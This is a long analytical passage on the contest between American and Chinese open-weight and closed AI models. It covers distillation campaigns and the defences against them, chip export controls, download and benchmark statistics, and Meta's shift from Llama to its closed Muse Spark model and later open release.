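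To distil a closed model, a developer sends it many carefully chosen requests and trains its own model on the answers. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because they show the new model how to reach a result. The developer can also have the closed model grade the new model's work and use the grades as rewards in training. None of this requires the closed model's weights, and the company that owns the model can't stop it completely while still selling answers to the public.

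On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | written-out reasoning, grading of answers, evasive answers on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, tool use, control of a computer |
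| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the coordination of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. The campaigns used about 24,000 accounts, averaging roughly 700 exchanges each, few enough for many of them to pass as ordinary customers. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. In June Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run an even larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges in 44 days.

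DeepSeek accounts for 150,000 of the exchanges in the table, less than 1% of the total. That many could still matter, since DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples to distil its own R1 into smaller models, but they are unlikely to explain most of what DeepSeek's models can do. MiniMax's 13 million could have shaped a model much more.

OpenAI and Google made similar disclosures that winter. Just Security reported that Microsoft had noticed as early as 2024 that people apparently connected with DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface. The accusers all compete with the companies they accused. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington denied the allegations and said Beijing took protecting intellectual property very seriously.

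The American government took the companies' side. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mainly Chinese groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" and promised to share intelligence with American developers. A day earlier a House committee had advanced a bill to publish a list of offenders and allow sanctions against them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supported these steps but conceded that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory's work. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI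 models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) put the amount extracted since 2024 at billions of tokens.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had still not put the accused companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The companies' own defences seem to have had more effect. Customers who build software on Claude could previously edit earlier parts of a conversation, and some used this to draw out the model's recorded reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that new accounts can no longer do this on several recent models, and that no account can on the two newest. Anthropic also began to detect bulk extraction automatically, cut suspicious accounts' quotas and charge for some malicious requests that returned nothing useful. Zhou reported that Anthropic told customers these measures had reduced the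 amount of reasoning that could be extracted by 90 to 99%, with some lost sales and inconvenience to legitimate users.

That figure measures how much reasoning leaks out, not directly how far Chinese models fall behind, but there is some evidence on that too. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who said in November that Z.ai had missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because safeguards against distillation were working better. The sources were anonymous, and a company that is late has reason to blame somebody else. But if they are right, closed developers can deny China more than the letter conceded. To do so, they must guard their models' outputs as well as the weights, and a developer of open-weight models can guard neither. Anybody who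 downloads Llama can collect its answers in private and train other models on them, as Meta's licence allows.

### What Chinese laboratories built themselves

Moonshot could not have produced Kimi K3 merely by copying answers from Claude. Distillation can teach a model a great deal, but the developer still has to design the model, gather the rest of its training data and train it on thousands of chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as the largest Llama 3.1.

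DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made its name, on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American restrictions. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that after the American chip restrictions of October 2022, Chinese researchers shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and fine-tuning only part of their weights. Chinese researchers would keep those skills even if an American company stopped publishing its models.

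None of the three laboratories worked without American technology. DeepSeek used American chips, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that R1 had drawn on OpenAI's models. Chinese developers also used open American models extensively, according to Jin and colleagues. So nobody knows how long these laboratories would have needed without American help. In July 2026, Anthropic published Amodei's view that distillation could bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. If he is right, keeping weights secret gains only months, while cutting off distillation might gain considerably more.

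### Chip export controls

Chips are harder to copy than model weights because China cannot yet reproduce the supply chain for advanced AI processors at scale. A government that wants to slow Chinese AI therefore has a better chance of doing so by restricting chips than by keeping weights secret. Zuckerberg accepted this in the essay that Meta published in August 2026, writing that export controls on chips "have been successful for slowing the progress of foreign labs" and should continue. Amodei, who disagreed with him about much else, called restricting chips the most efficient way to keep authoritarian governments from building the most powerful models.

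Moonshot came close to the American frontier with Kimi K3 after almost four years of increasingly strict chip controls, but that doesn't prove the controls failed. Anthropic had already argued in February that people were wrongly taking rapid Chinese progress as proof that controls didn't work. It said part of that progress came from distillation, which itself requires advanced chips when done on a large scale. Chinese developers also appear to have been short of computing power. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. This fits Zuckerberg's word "slowing", but nobody can observe how fast Moonshot would have moved with unlimited chips.

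Controls may also have helped create the competition that American open models now face. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied the code of projects related to language models to build on it. Around major American policy announcements, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project for those associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. They saw this as consistent with Chinese developers turning to open systems that no foreign government can cut off. The evidence is a correlation, and the Chinese government was already promoting open source before the controls tightened.

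For years Chinese companies could also avoid the controls, which restricted shipments of chips to China, by renting the same chips in data centres in other countries. According to the Business Times, the New York Times reported that one firm had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences when overseas data centres give Chinese companies access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips.

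Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter said. Suppose each new Moonshot model matches the American frontier of four months earlier, and American models keep improving steadily. With a release every six months, Moonshot would be 4 months behind on release day and 10 months behind just before the next release, for an average of 7. Releasing every 12 months would put it between 4 and 16 months behind, for an average of 10. The gap would grow further if a lack of chips also made each release weaker. Moonshot's expectations date from the first week of a new rule, and Z.ai responded to its own delay by releasing GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches the performance of models three or four times the size.

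Export controls also increase the benefit of keeping weights closed. A shortage of chips lengthens both the time to build and the time to distil in the formula above, so secrecy can gain a longer delay. An open release works against the controls because it gives a laboratory a model trained with the kind of computing power they are meant to deny it. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama on up to 16,000 advanced processors, but anybody who downloads it can run it on 16. Zuckerberg praised the controls and promised more open models in the same essay, but did not discuss how the two conflict. The conflict is more serious the further the open models are ahead of what China already has.

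### What a two-month lead is worth

In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that the release of any one model would not give rivals a large advantage. In his 2026 essay, he wrote that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" and warned that a policy delaying American releases by as little as a month could add "significant risk" to American leadership. These concerns seem at first to conflict with his defense of distillation, which helps followers catch up. He wanted to protect it on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

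Zuckerberg's 2024 and 2026 statements can be partly reconciled. In 2024 he was discussing a model that had roughly caught up with its closed competitors, so releasing Llama 3.1 gave away no lead. In 2026 he was discussing the value of being ahead when customers want the best model available and competitors copy new ideas within months. Both statements fit a policy of publishing a model once others have something comparable and keeping a better one closed for as long as it stays better. A developer with a two-month lead could wait two months, release the weights and lose very little. Meta's decision in October 2026 to release a weaker model while keeping its strongest one closed is consistent with this policy.

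Distillation is harder to fit into this account. Zuckerberg raised it while discussing how American open models could become the best in the world. He complained that American developers face restrictions on training data that foreign ones escape, so he may have wanted mainly to let American companies learn from one another. That would help those that are behind, including Meta, and the country could still rely on chip controls to stay ahead of China. He could consistently add that nobody should be allowed to use fake accounts or evade a ban on sales to China. Meta had signed an open letter in July that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organised in support of open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In his reply to the letter, Amodei agreed with the signatories that "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" should deal with concerns about distillation.

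This is the most charitable reading, and Zuckerberg didn't spell it out. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) contrasted his defence of distillation with the Trump administration's promise to crack down on Chinese companies that practise it. His principle as written covers Moonshot as well as Meta, since both can observe what Claude writes. In the invented example above, a Chinese laboratory allowed to distil catches up after 5 months instead of 12, even with the weights secure. Unless Zuckerberg would limit who may learn from American models and how, his principle could shorten the American lead by far more than the two months he was anxious to keep.

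## Did openness keep the United States in the lead?

Zuckerberg claimed that restricting American work to closed development would make the United States less likely to lead. In December 2026 the most capable models were still American, and they were closed. But the United States had lost the lead in adoption to Chinese companies, whose open-weight models developers downloaded and adapted far more often. How far this supports Zuckerberg's letter depends on when and why the United States lost that lead.

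### The ATOM Report's count

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, followed about 1,500 prominent language models on Hugging Face and assigned each to the country where its developer is headquartered. Lambert has a stake in the findings because he runs the ATOM Project, which campaigns for investment in open models, but he and Brand published their list of models.

For the period up to July 2025, they used monthly figures that Hugging Face gave them for six leading developers, after removing abnormal spikes. Since then, their own program has recorded every model's total each day. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their totals.

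| | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | New in that year | Share of new downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 1,053 million | 62% |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 546 million | 32% |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 98 million | 6% |

American models had nearly twice as many downloads as Chinese ones in March 2025, but Chinese models overtook them in late July. American models still gained three times as many downloads that year as in the whole period before it, but the Chinese total grew almost twelvefold.

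Most of the Chinese growth came from Alibaba's Qwen family, which passed Llama in September 2025. By March 2026 Qwen had 942 million downloads and Llama 476 million.

Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives whose makers had named the original model and that had more than five downloads. They excluded copies merely repackaged to run on a home computer. In August 2024, the month after the letter, 44% of new derivatives came from Meta's models. By February 2026, Meta's share had fallen to 11% and Qwen's was 69%.

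Neither count measures how much people use a model once they have it. Lambert and Brand measured use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models hosted by many companies. Among the ten most used open models each month, the Chinese share of the text processed rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months. Meta's share peaked at 37.4% in January 2025 and was zero by August because no Llama model was still in the top ten.

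### Why small models dominate the download counts

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads in the ATOM count. A small model costs little to run and fits on an ordinary computer, so many people try one. Programmers also build small models into automated tests, which may fetch the files again on every run, and each request counts as a download. A company that serves a very large model to a million customers may download it once and keep its own copy. Lambert and Brand wrote that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion.

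Download counts favour Alibaba, which publishes models in many sizes. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Part of Qwen's lead therefore comes from experiments and automated tests. But Chinese developers also lead on OpenRouter, where large models account for most usage, mainly because of DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi. OpenRouter usage has different weaknesses as a measure, so the lead is unlikely to be only a result of how downloads are counted.

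Llama 3.1 has lasted better than Meta's overall share suggests. In Lambert and Brand's count of 23 May 2026, its 8B version was the most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and its 70B version led among models with 50 to 100 billion. The 405B version, whose release prompted the letter, ranked second among models above 250 billion, with 20.6 million downloads to DeepSeek-R1's 24.8 million. These are lifetime totals, which favour older models, but many people evidently still found the Llama 3.1 models useful.

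To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand calculated

relative adoption = a model's downloads after a given number of days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 after 60. The Qwen3.5 model of similar size scored 6.7 after 60 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. So developers readily adopted good large models from American companies, but there were too few such releases to keep the United States in the lead overall.

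### What scientists use

Download counts don't show who downloaded a model. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, studied use among scientists by searching 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. He trained classifiers to separate articles whose authors had used a model from those that only mentioned one, and to discard statements about using ChatGPT to polish the text. That left 157,446 articles published between January 2023 and June 2026.

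Articles that used a single family of models are the most informative, because their authors had to choose one family over the others. OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9% of these articles in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Qwen reached 22.0%. Llama peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and then fell to 8.6%.

Much of the shift took place among researchers in China. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of the 2026 papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. An estimated 18.5% of the latter group used some other open model, twice the share that used a Chinese one. China's adoption lead in science therefore seems to come largely from its own researchers, and Western open models are still ahead elsewhere.

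Jin and colleagues, by contrast, found that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, and that American companies' researchers often refer to them. Researchers can refer to a model without running it, which may explain part of the disagreement. They found almost no references to Qwen or DeepSeek in American patents, although Llama, ChatGPT and Claude appear often. They suspected that companies use Chinese models more than they admit in documents that lawyers review. But companies may instead avoid these models in products they intend to patent, and the patents alone can't show which explanation is right.

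### Counts from later in 2026

More recent figures show Qwen further ahead. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, cited a Hugging Face report from August that counted more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen in six months, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Zhang writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Qwen figure is also hard to reconcile with Lambert and Brand's 942 million for Qwen's whole history up to March, though their list leaves out several kinds of model and they filtered part of the data.

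Other counts are less lopsided. The Chinese financial journalist 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that Chinese models had 41% of downloads in Hugging Face's spring 2026 review. That was more than the American share but well below the 56% calculated from the ATOM totals. Counts of derivatives also vary. In August the Qwen team claimed more than 300,000, while Hugging Face counted just over 170,000 in its autumn review, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). China leads in all of these counts, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which models each count includes.

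### The frontier lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Researchers measure how far behind another model is by counting the time between its release and that of the earliest leading model with the same score.

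*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Others have looked at narrower abilities. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) described hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) gave a later estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

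| Measured by | Comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models with American ones | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | open models with closed ones | 4 on average |
| Clark, July 2026 | open with closed, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | open with closed, furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | open with closed, hacking | 6 to 7 |
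| 凤凰网, December 2026 | open with closed, a combined ranking | 2 to 5 |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | best open model with closed ones | 3 |

The best open models in 2026 are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is roughly the gap between China and the United States. The gap is smaller on general benchmarks than on tests of hacking or spatial reasoning, possibly because developers train hardest for the abilities that well-known benchmarks measure.

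Open models have stayed a few months behind closed ones since the letter, and the gap has not shrunk steadily. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind that November. The larger change is that an American company made the leading open model in July 2024 and Chinese companies have made it since. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, according to Lambert and Brand.

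Kimi K3 briefly persuaded some people that the United States had lost its frontier lead too. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of building the visible parts of websites. But it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's broader main index, behind those same two models, according to Interconnects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it did better on benchmarks than in practical work, and noted that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the trend for Chinese models. By 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337.

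News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound negligible. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) at around 3%. Such figures depend on the scale. On Epoch's index, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 126, only 21% below the 159 that GPT-5.5 Pro scored three years later, although the newer model can do far more. A gap in months is easier to interpret, and three months is a real but short lead.

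### America's new open models

American companies published few large open models of their own in the first half of 2026. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"* summarises Hugging Face's summer review, which compared the largest open model from each country month by month. The Chinese models ranged from 754 billion to 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of the seven months to July, the largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion. Most of the American releases above 100 billion were Chinese models fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to particular chips.

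The models were far apart in ability scores as well as in size. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had 151.6 points and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then nine months old, had 140.8. Meta's Muse Spark had 155.1, so Meta could already build a model that compared well with the best Chinese open ones, but at that point it had not released the weights.

Two releases in the autumn narrowed the gap. In October Meta published Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model to date. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reported Meta's claim that the model rivalled leading Chinese ones and in some cases outperformed them. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters.

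| Model | Weights | Score on 3 December | Days since a closed model first reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | closed | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | open | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | open | 323 | 177 |

In Raschka's comparison, Ergo leads the American open models, so Meta's description of Muse Spark Open held for less than seven weeks. By his figures, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, which is about three months behind the best closed model.

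Results on individual tests are more mixed. 凤凰网 reported that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks in a software engineering test that ran all models with the same tools. GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in a web design test, with a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens compared with $50 for Claude. An American open model therefore has to compete with Chinese models that are cheap and, for some jobs, as good as the leading closed models.

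More than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*, whereas Meta released Muse Spark Open under "limited commercial terms".

### What an adoption lead is worth

Zuckerberg expected Llama to become a standard like Linux. A standard operating system tends to last because programs written for it often need a lot of work to run on another. Open models have not worked like that so far. The French company Mistral accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, Meta led in the second half of 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen has led since. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash accounted for 27.2% of open-model use by the month after its release. Developers who use such a service can often switch models by changing a line or two of code. Switching is slower for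 a company that has fine-tuned a model and built products around it, as the House committees found when they asked American businesses about Chinese models. Even so, Meta did not keep its lead for long, and Alibaba may not either.

An adoption lead also brings in less money than it might seem, because anyone can host an open model and its developer earns nothing from a download. Some of the benefit goes to American companies, since a popular Chinese model that runs well on Nvidia processors gives people another reason to buy them. Nvidia and AMD each published over 200 new models on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, more than anyone else, and many were versions tuned to their own chips. 华尔街见闻 reported Hugging Face's view that the two companies were using models to show off their hardware.

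Open models can still take business away from closed ones. Most corporate work doesn't need the best model available, and Axios quoted an investor who expected open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' requests. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. On Vercel, a platform for building web applications, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙. If this continues, American closed developers may be left with only the hardest few per cent of the work, or have to cut their prices and have less to spend on the next model. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warned that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Investors are still backing the closed developers. Private investment in AI was $285.9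 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web, though these exclude Chinese state money.

China's government benefits more directly from influence over what models write. As more people build on Chinese models, the political faults that CAISI and CrowdStrike found can spread further. Their tests measured what the models produce, not whether readers believe it. Most people who use a small Qwen model for routine work such as sorting invoices will also never ask it about political topics such as Taiwan.

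Depending on Chinese open models is less risky than depending on a closed supplier. The United States could order Anthropic or OpenAI to cut off a foreign customer, but nobody in China can switch off a copy of Qwen running on a server in the United States. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights for new models, however, businesses that rely on them would be left with ageing ones until somebody else filled the gap. Alibaba already offers some of its stronger models, such as Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through a paid interface, according to Epoch AI's table.

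China may be gaining independence more than power over other countries. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese policy documents going back to 2015 link openness to three aims: drawing in developers, shaping technical standards, and relying less on foreign technology. The last aim doesn't require anyone abroad to use Qwen.

### Washington's response

On 23 July 2025, exactly a year after Zuckerberg's letter, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan argued that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and that America needed leading open models "founded on American values". It proposed giving startups and academics easier access to computing power and encouraging smaller businesses to adopt open models. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights.

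This was close to Zuckerberg's position and came as China was taking the lead in downloads. OpenAI released gpt-oss two weeks later, too soon for the plan to have prompted it. Most of the large American open models arrived more than a year after that. The Department of Energy has since started a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which Jin and colleagues cite as a sign of growing official interest in open models for research. But encouragement does not fund training, and a company that spends billions of dollars on a model still needs a reason to give it away.

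In the summer of 2026, the debate shifted to whether the government should block Chinese models. Zuckerberg opposed this, telling the Financial Times that a ban was "not an effective solution" and that the United States should find out where it was behind and fix those bottlenecks (Constantin, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models*). A group of startups had also urged President Trump not to ban the models. Zuckerberg implicitly criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for pressing the government to restrict powerful models, which he thought would concentrate power in too few hands.

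A ban on Chinese open models would stop American companies from building products on models with hidden political faults, but it would do little for American leadership. Developers in Brazil or Indonesia could go on using Qwen, while American developers would lose the models on which most large American open releases were based in early 2026. Closed American developers would gain customers at home. So would Meta, which was about to publish an open model of its own, so Zuckerberg was to some extent arguing against his company's interest when he opposed a ban. But he also had reason to oppose one, because a government that restricted Chinese open weights on security grounds might later restrict Meta's.

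### Three readings of the result

The dates don't fit very well with the view that the letter was right and that American companies lost the lead in open models by closing theirs. Chinese open models became more capable than American ones in December 2024 and overtook them in downloads in July 2025, while Meta was still publishing its best models and no law stopped anybody from doing so. Meta closed its flagship only in April 2026, after developers had left Llama for better models. The view makes more sense if it refers to the whole American industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their strongest models closed throughout, and the popularity of gpt-oss suggests that an open model as strong as those would have found many users.

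The companies that kept the United States ahead at the frontier did not publish their models' weights, which counts against the letter's view that the American advantage lay in open and decentralised innovation. But these companies had far more money than their Chinese competitors and better access to advanced chips, so closed development may have had little to do with their success. They also use open source software and published research, which a stricter policy of secrecy might have taken away. Zuckerberg's letter claimed only that forcing everyone to close would make American leadership less likely. The United States never tried that policy, so its effect remains unknown.

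The third reading fits the evidence best. Openness did spread models, as Zuckerberg expected, but he was wrong about who would benefit. When he wrote, Meta was the leading publisher of open models, and he treated that as a lasting American strength. But any company with a good model can publish it. Alibaba offered models in more sizes, released new versions often and soon had stronger models, and developers had no particular loyalty to Meta. Openness helped whichever country published the best models, and from late 2024 that was China. American businesses, researchers and chip makers also gained from having cheap Chinese models to build on, but that did not keep the United States in the lead.

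### How the letter's forecasts turned out

Zuckerberg predicted that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry from 2025, but no Llama model has led since. Even the original claim of parity was a little generous. SemiAnalysis combined four tests and gave Llama 3.1 405B a score of 86, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3 did match GPT-4o in December 2024, with a score of 94.1. Meta's Muse Spark came within a few points of the leaders on Epoch's index in April 2026, but it was a closed model and did not carry the Llama name.

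Llama did not become the industry standard either, though for some months after the letter it looked as if it might. Zuckerberg had made staying competitive a condition, and Llama fell behind while it was still open. Download figures show that the old Llama 3.1 models remain widely used. But Linux became a standard because people kept improving it, whereas Llama users who wanted something better have mostly moved to other models.

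Zuckerberg's forecast about developers in general did best. He expected most of them to begin using mainly open models, and their share to keep growing. The share has grown steadily in Dunivin's sample of scientific papers, where 44.0% of those that used a single family of models used an open one in 2026. On Vercel, open models received nearly a third of requests. Both figures are below half, and neither sample represents all developers, many of whom use open models for routine work and closed ones for difficult tasks. Zuckerberg gave no date, so his forecast may still come true, but Chinese models have accounted for most of the growth he predicted.

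## What Meta itself did, 2025 to 2026

Llama was already losing ground to Chinese models when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Over the next eighteen months, Meta rebuilt its AI research, withheld the weights of its best model, began selling access to that model, and then published the weights of a weaker one.

### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Llama 4 came in two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick. Meta entered an experimental version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, on the voting site Arena, where it took second place. The downloadable version ranked far lower. *Life After Llama*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recalled allegations that the training data had contained answers to test questions, which Meta denied. Users also reported mixed quality, which Meta attributed to software bugs, according to Particle.news' *Meta's AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall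 for Frontier Models*.

In June 2025 Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old who had co-founded and run Scale AI, a startup that prepares training data. Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026) valued the deal at $14 billion. Wang took charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) described the appointment as a bet that an outsider's urgency would succeed where Meta's existing AI teams, which had veteran researchers, had struggled.

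On 30 July 2025, a year and a week after the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg published a much shorter one, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, was now in sight, and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal version of it. He still wanted to share the benefits as widely as possible, but he warned that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened. He had presented openness in 2024 as a way to make AI safer, and was now treating it as something that could create new safety problems. Nolan took the warning as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

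Meta announced Muse Spark, the new group's first model, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described it as small and fast by design, with larger models in development. It ran in Meta's apps, and a few selected partners could try it through an API. Fortune (2026) noted that this made it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, which any developer could buy access to. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg promised on Threads that the Muse family would include new open source models.

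Many developers who had built on Llama took the news badly. The software engineer Addy Osmani described the reaction as a sense of loss. He sympathised with Meta because competition, safety and regulation gave it reasons to be cautious, but he hoped it would reconsider. Meta's shares jumped 6% that day, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), though investors may have been responding more to the model's quality than to its being closed.

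### What Meta released next

| Date | Model | How other people could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | download the weights |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta's apps, or an API for selected partners |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta's apps or the API |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | download the weights |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | closed, with no decision on the weights |
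| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | the API, or Muse Code, Meta's programming tool |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | a Muse Code subscription |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | download the weights, with limits on commercial use |

Muse Spark 1.1 was the first Spark model with an API (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*). In August, Meta launched the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer alongside Zuckerberg's essay and said it would also open the weights of a much stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, 2026). But when Muse Spark 1.3 came out three weeks later, Meta would not say whether it would open that model too (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

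Meta was just as vague about Muse Wonder on launch day. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had not said whether it would publish the weights. Wang later gave security and performance as reasons for keeping them private.

Muse Spark Open followed three days after Muse Wonder. It scored lower than Muse Spark 1.3, and some observers suspected that the extra safety training had damaged it. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thought instead that the model was probably Muse Spark 1.2, as Meta had promised in August, and that the safety training had lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by only about one point.

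The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token, so it needs a lot of memory but relatively little computation. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 816 gigabytes. Meta showed it running on two high-end Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. Few people own such machines, but a small company could afford them and run the whole model in its office.

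### The terms of Muse Spark Open

The licence restricts businesses more than Llama's did. Llama 3.1 was free for any company with up to 700 million monthly users. According to Lambert, a company that uses Muse Spark Open in its products needs a separate agreement with Meta if its whole business makes more than $20 million a month. A bank with five million customers could have built them a Llama chatbot without asking Meta. Under the new licence, it would probably have to negotiate with Meta first, though it could still use the model freely for its own research and internal work.

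Companies that put the model in a product must also display the words "Built with Muse" and follow an acceptable use policy. Lambert expected many to ignore the rules and Meta to pursue only the worst offenders. Even so, he thought Meta was taking an unnecessary risk by using an unusual licence, untested in court, while trying to win developers back.

The same conditions apply to derivatives and to text the model generates. Lambert therefore thought it legally unclear whether developers could safely train other models on that text. Llama 3.1's terms also put conditions on such training, but Meta had made a point of allowing it. The new terms are also in some tension with Zuckerberg's defence of distillation two months earlier.

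### Why Meta closed Muse Spark

People have offered several explanations for Meta's decision, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

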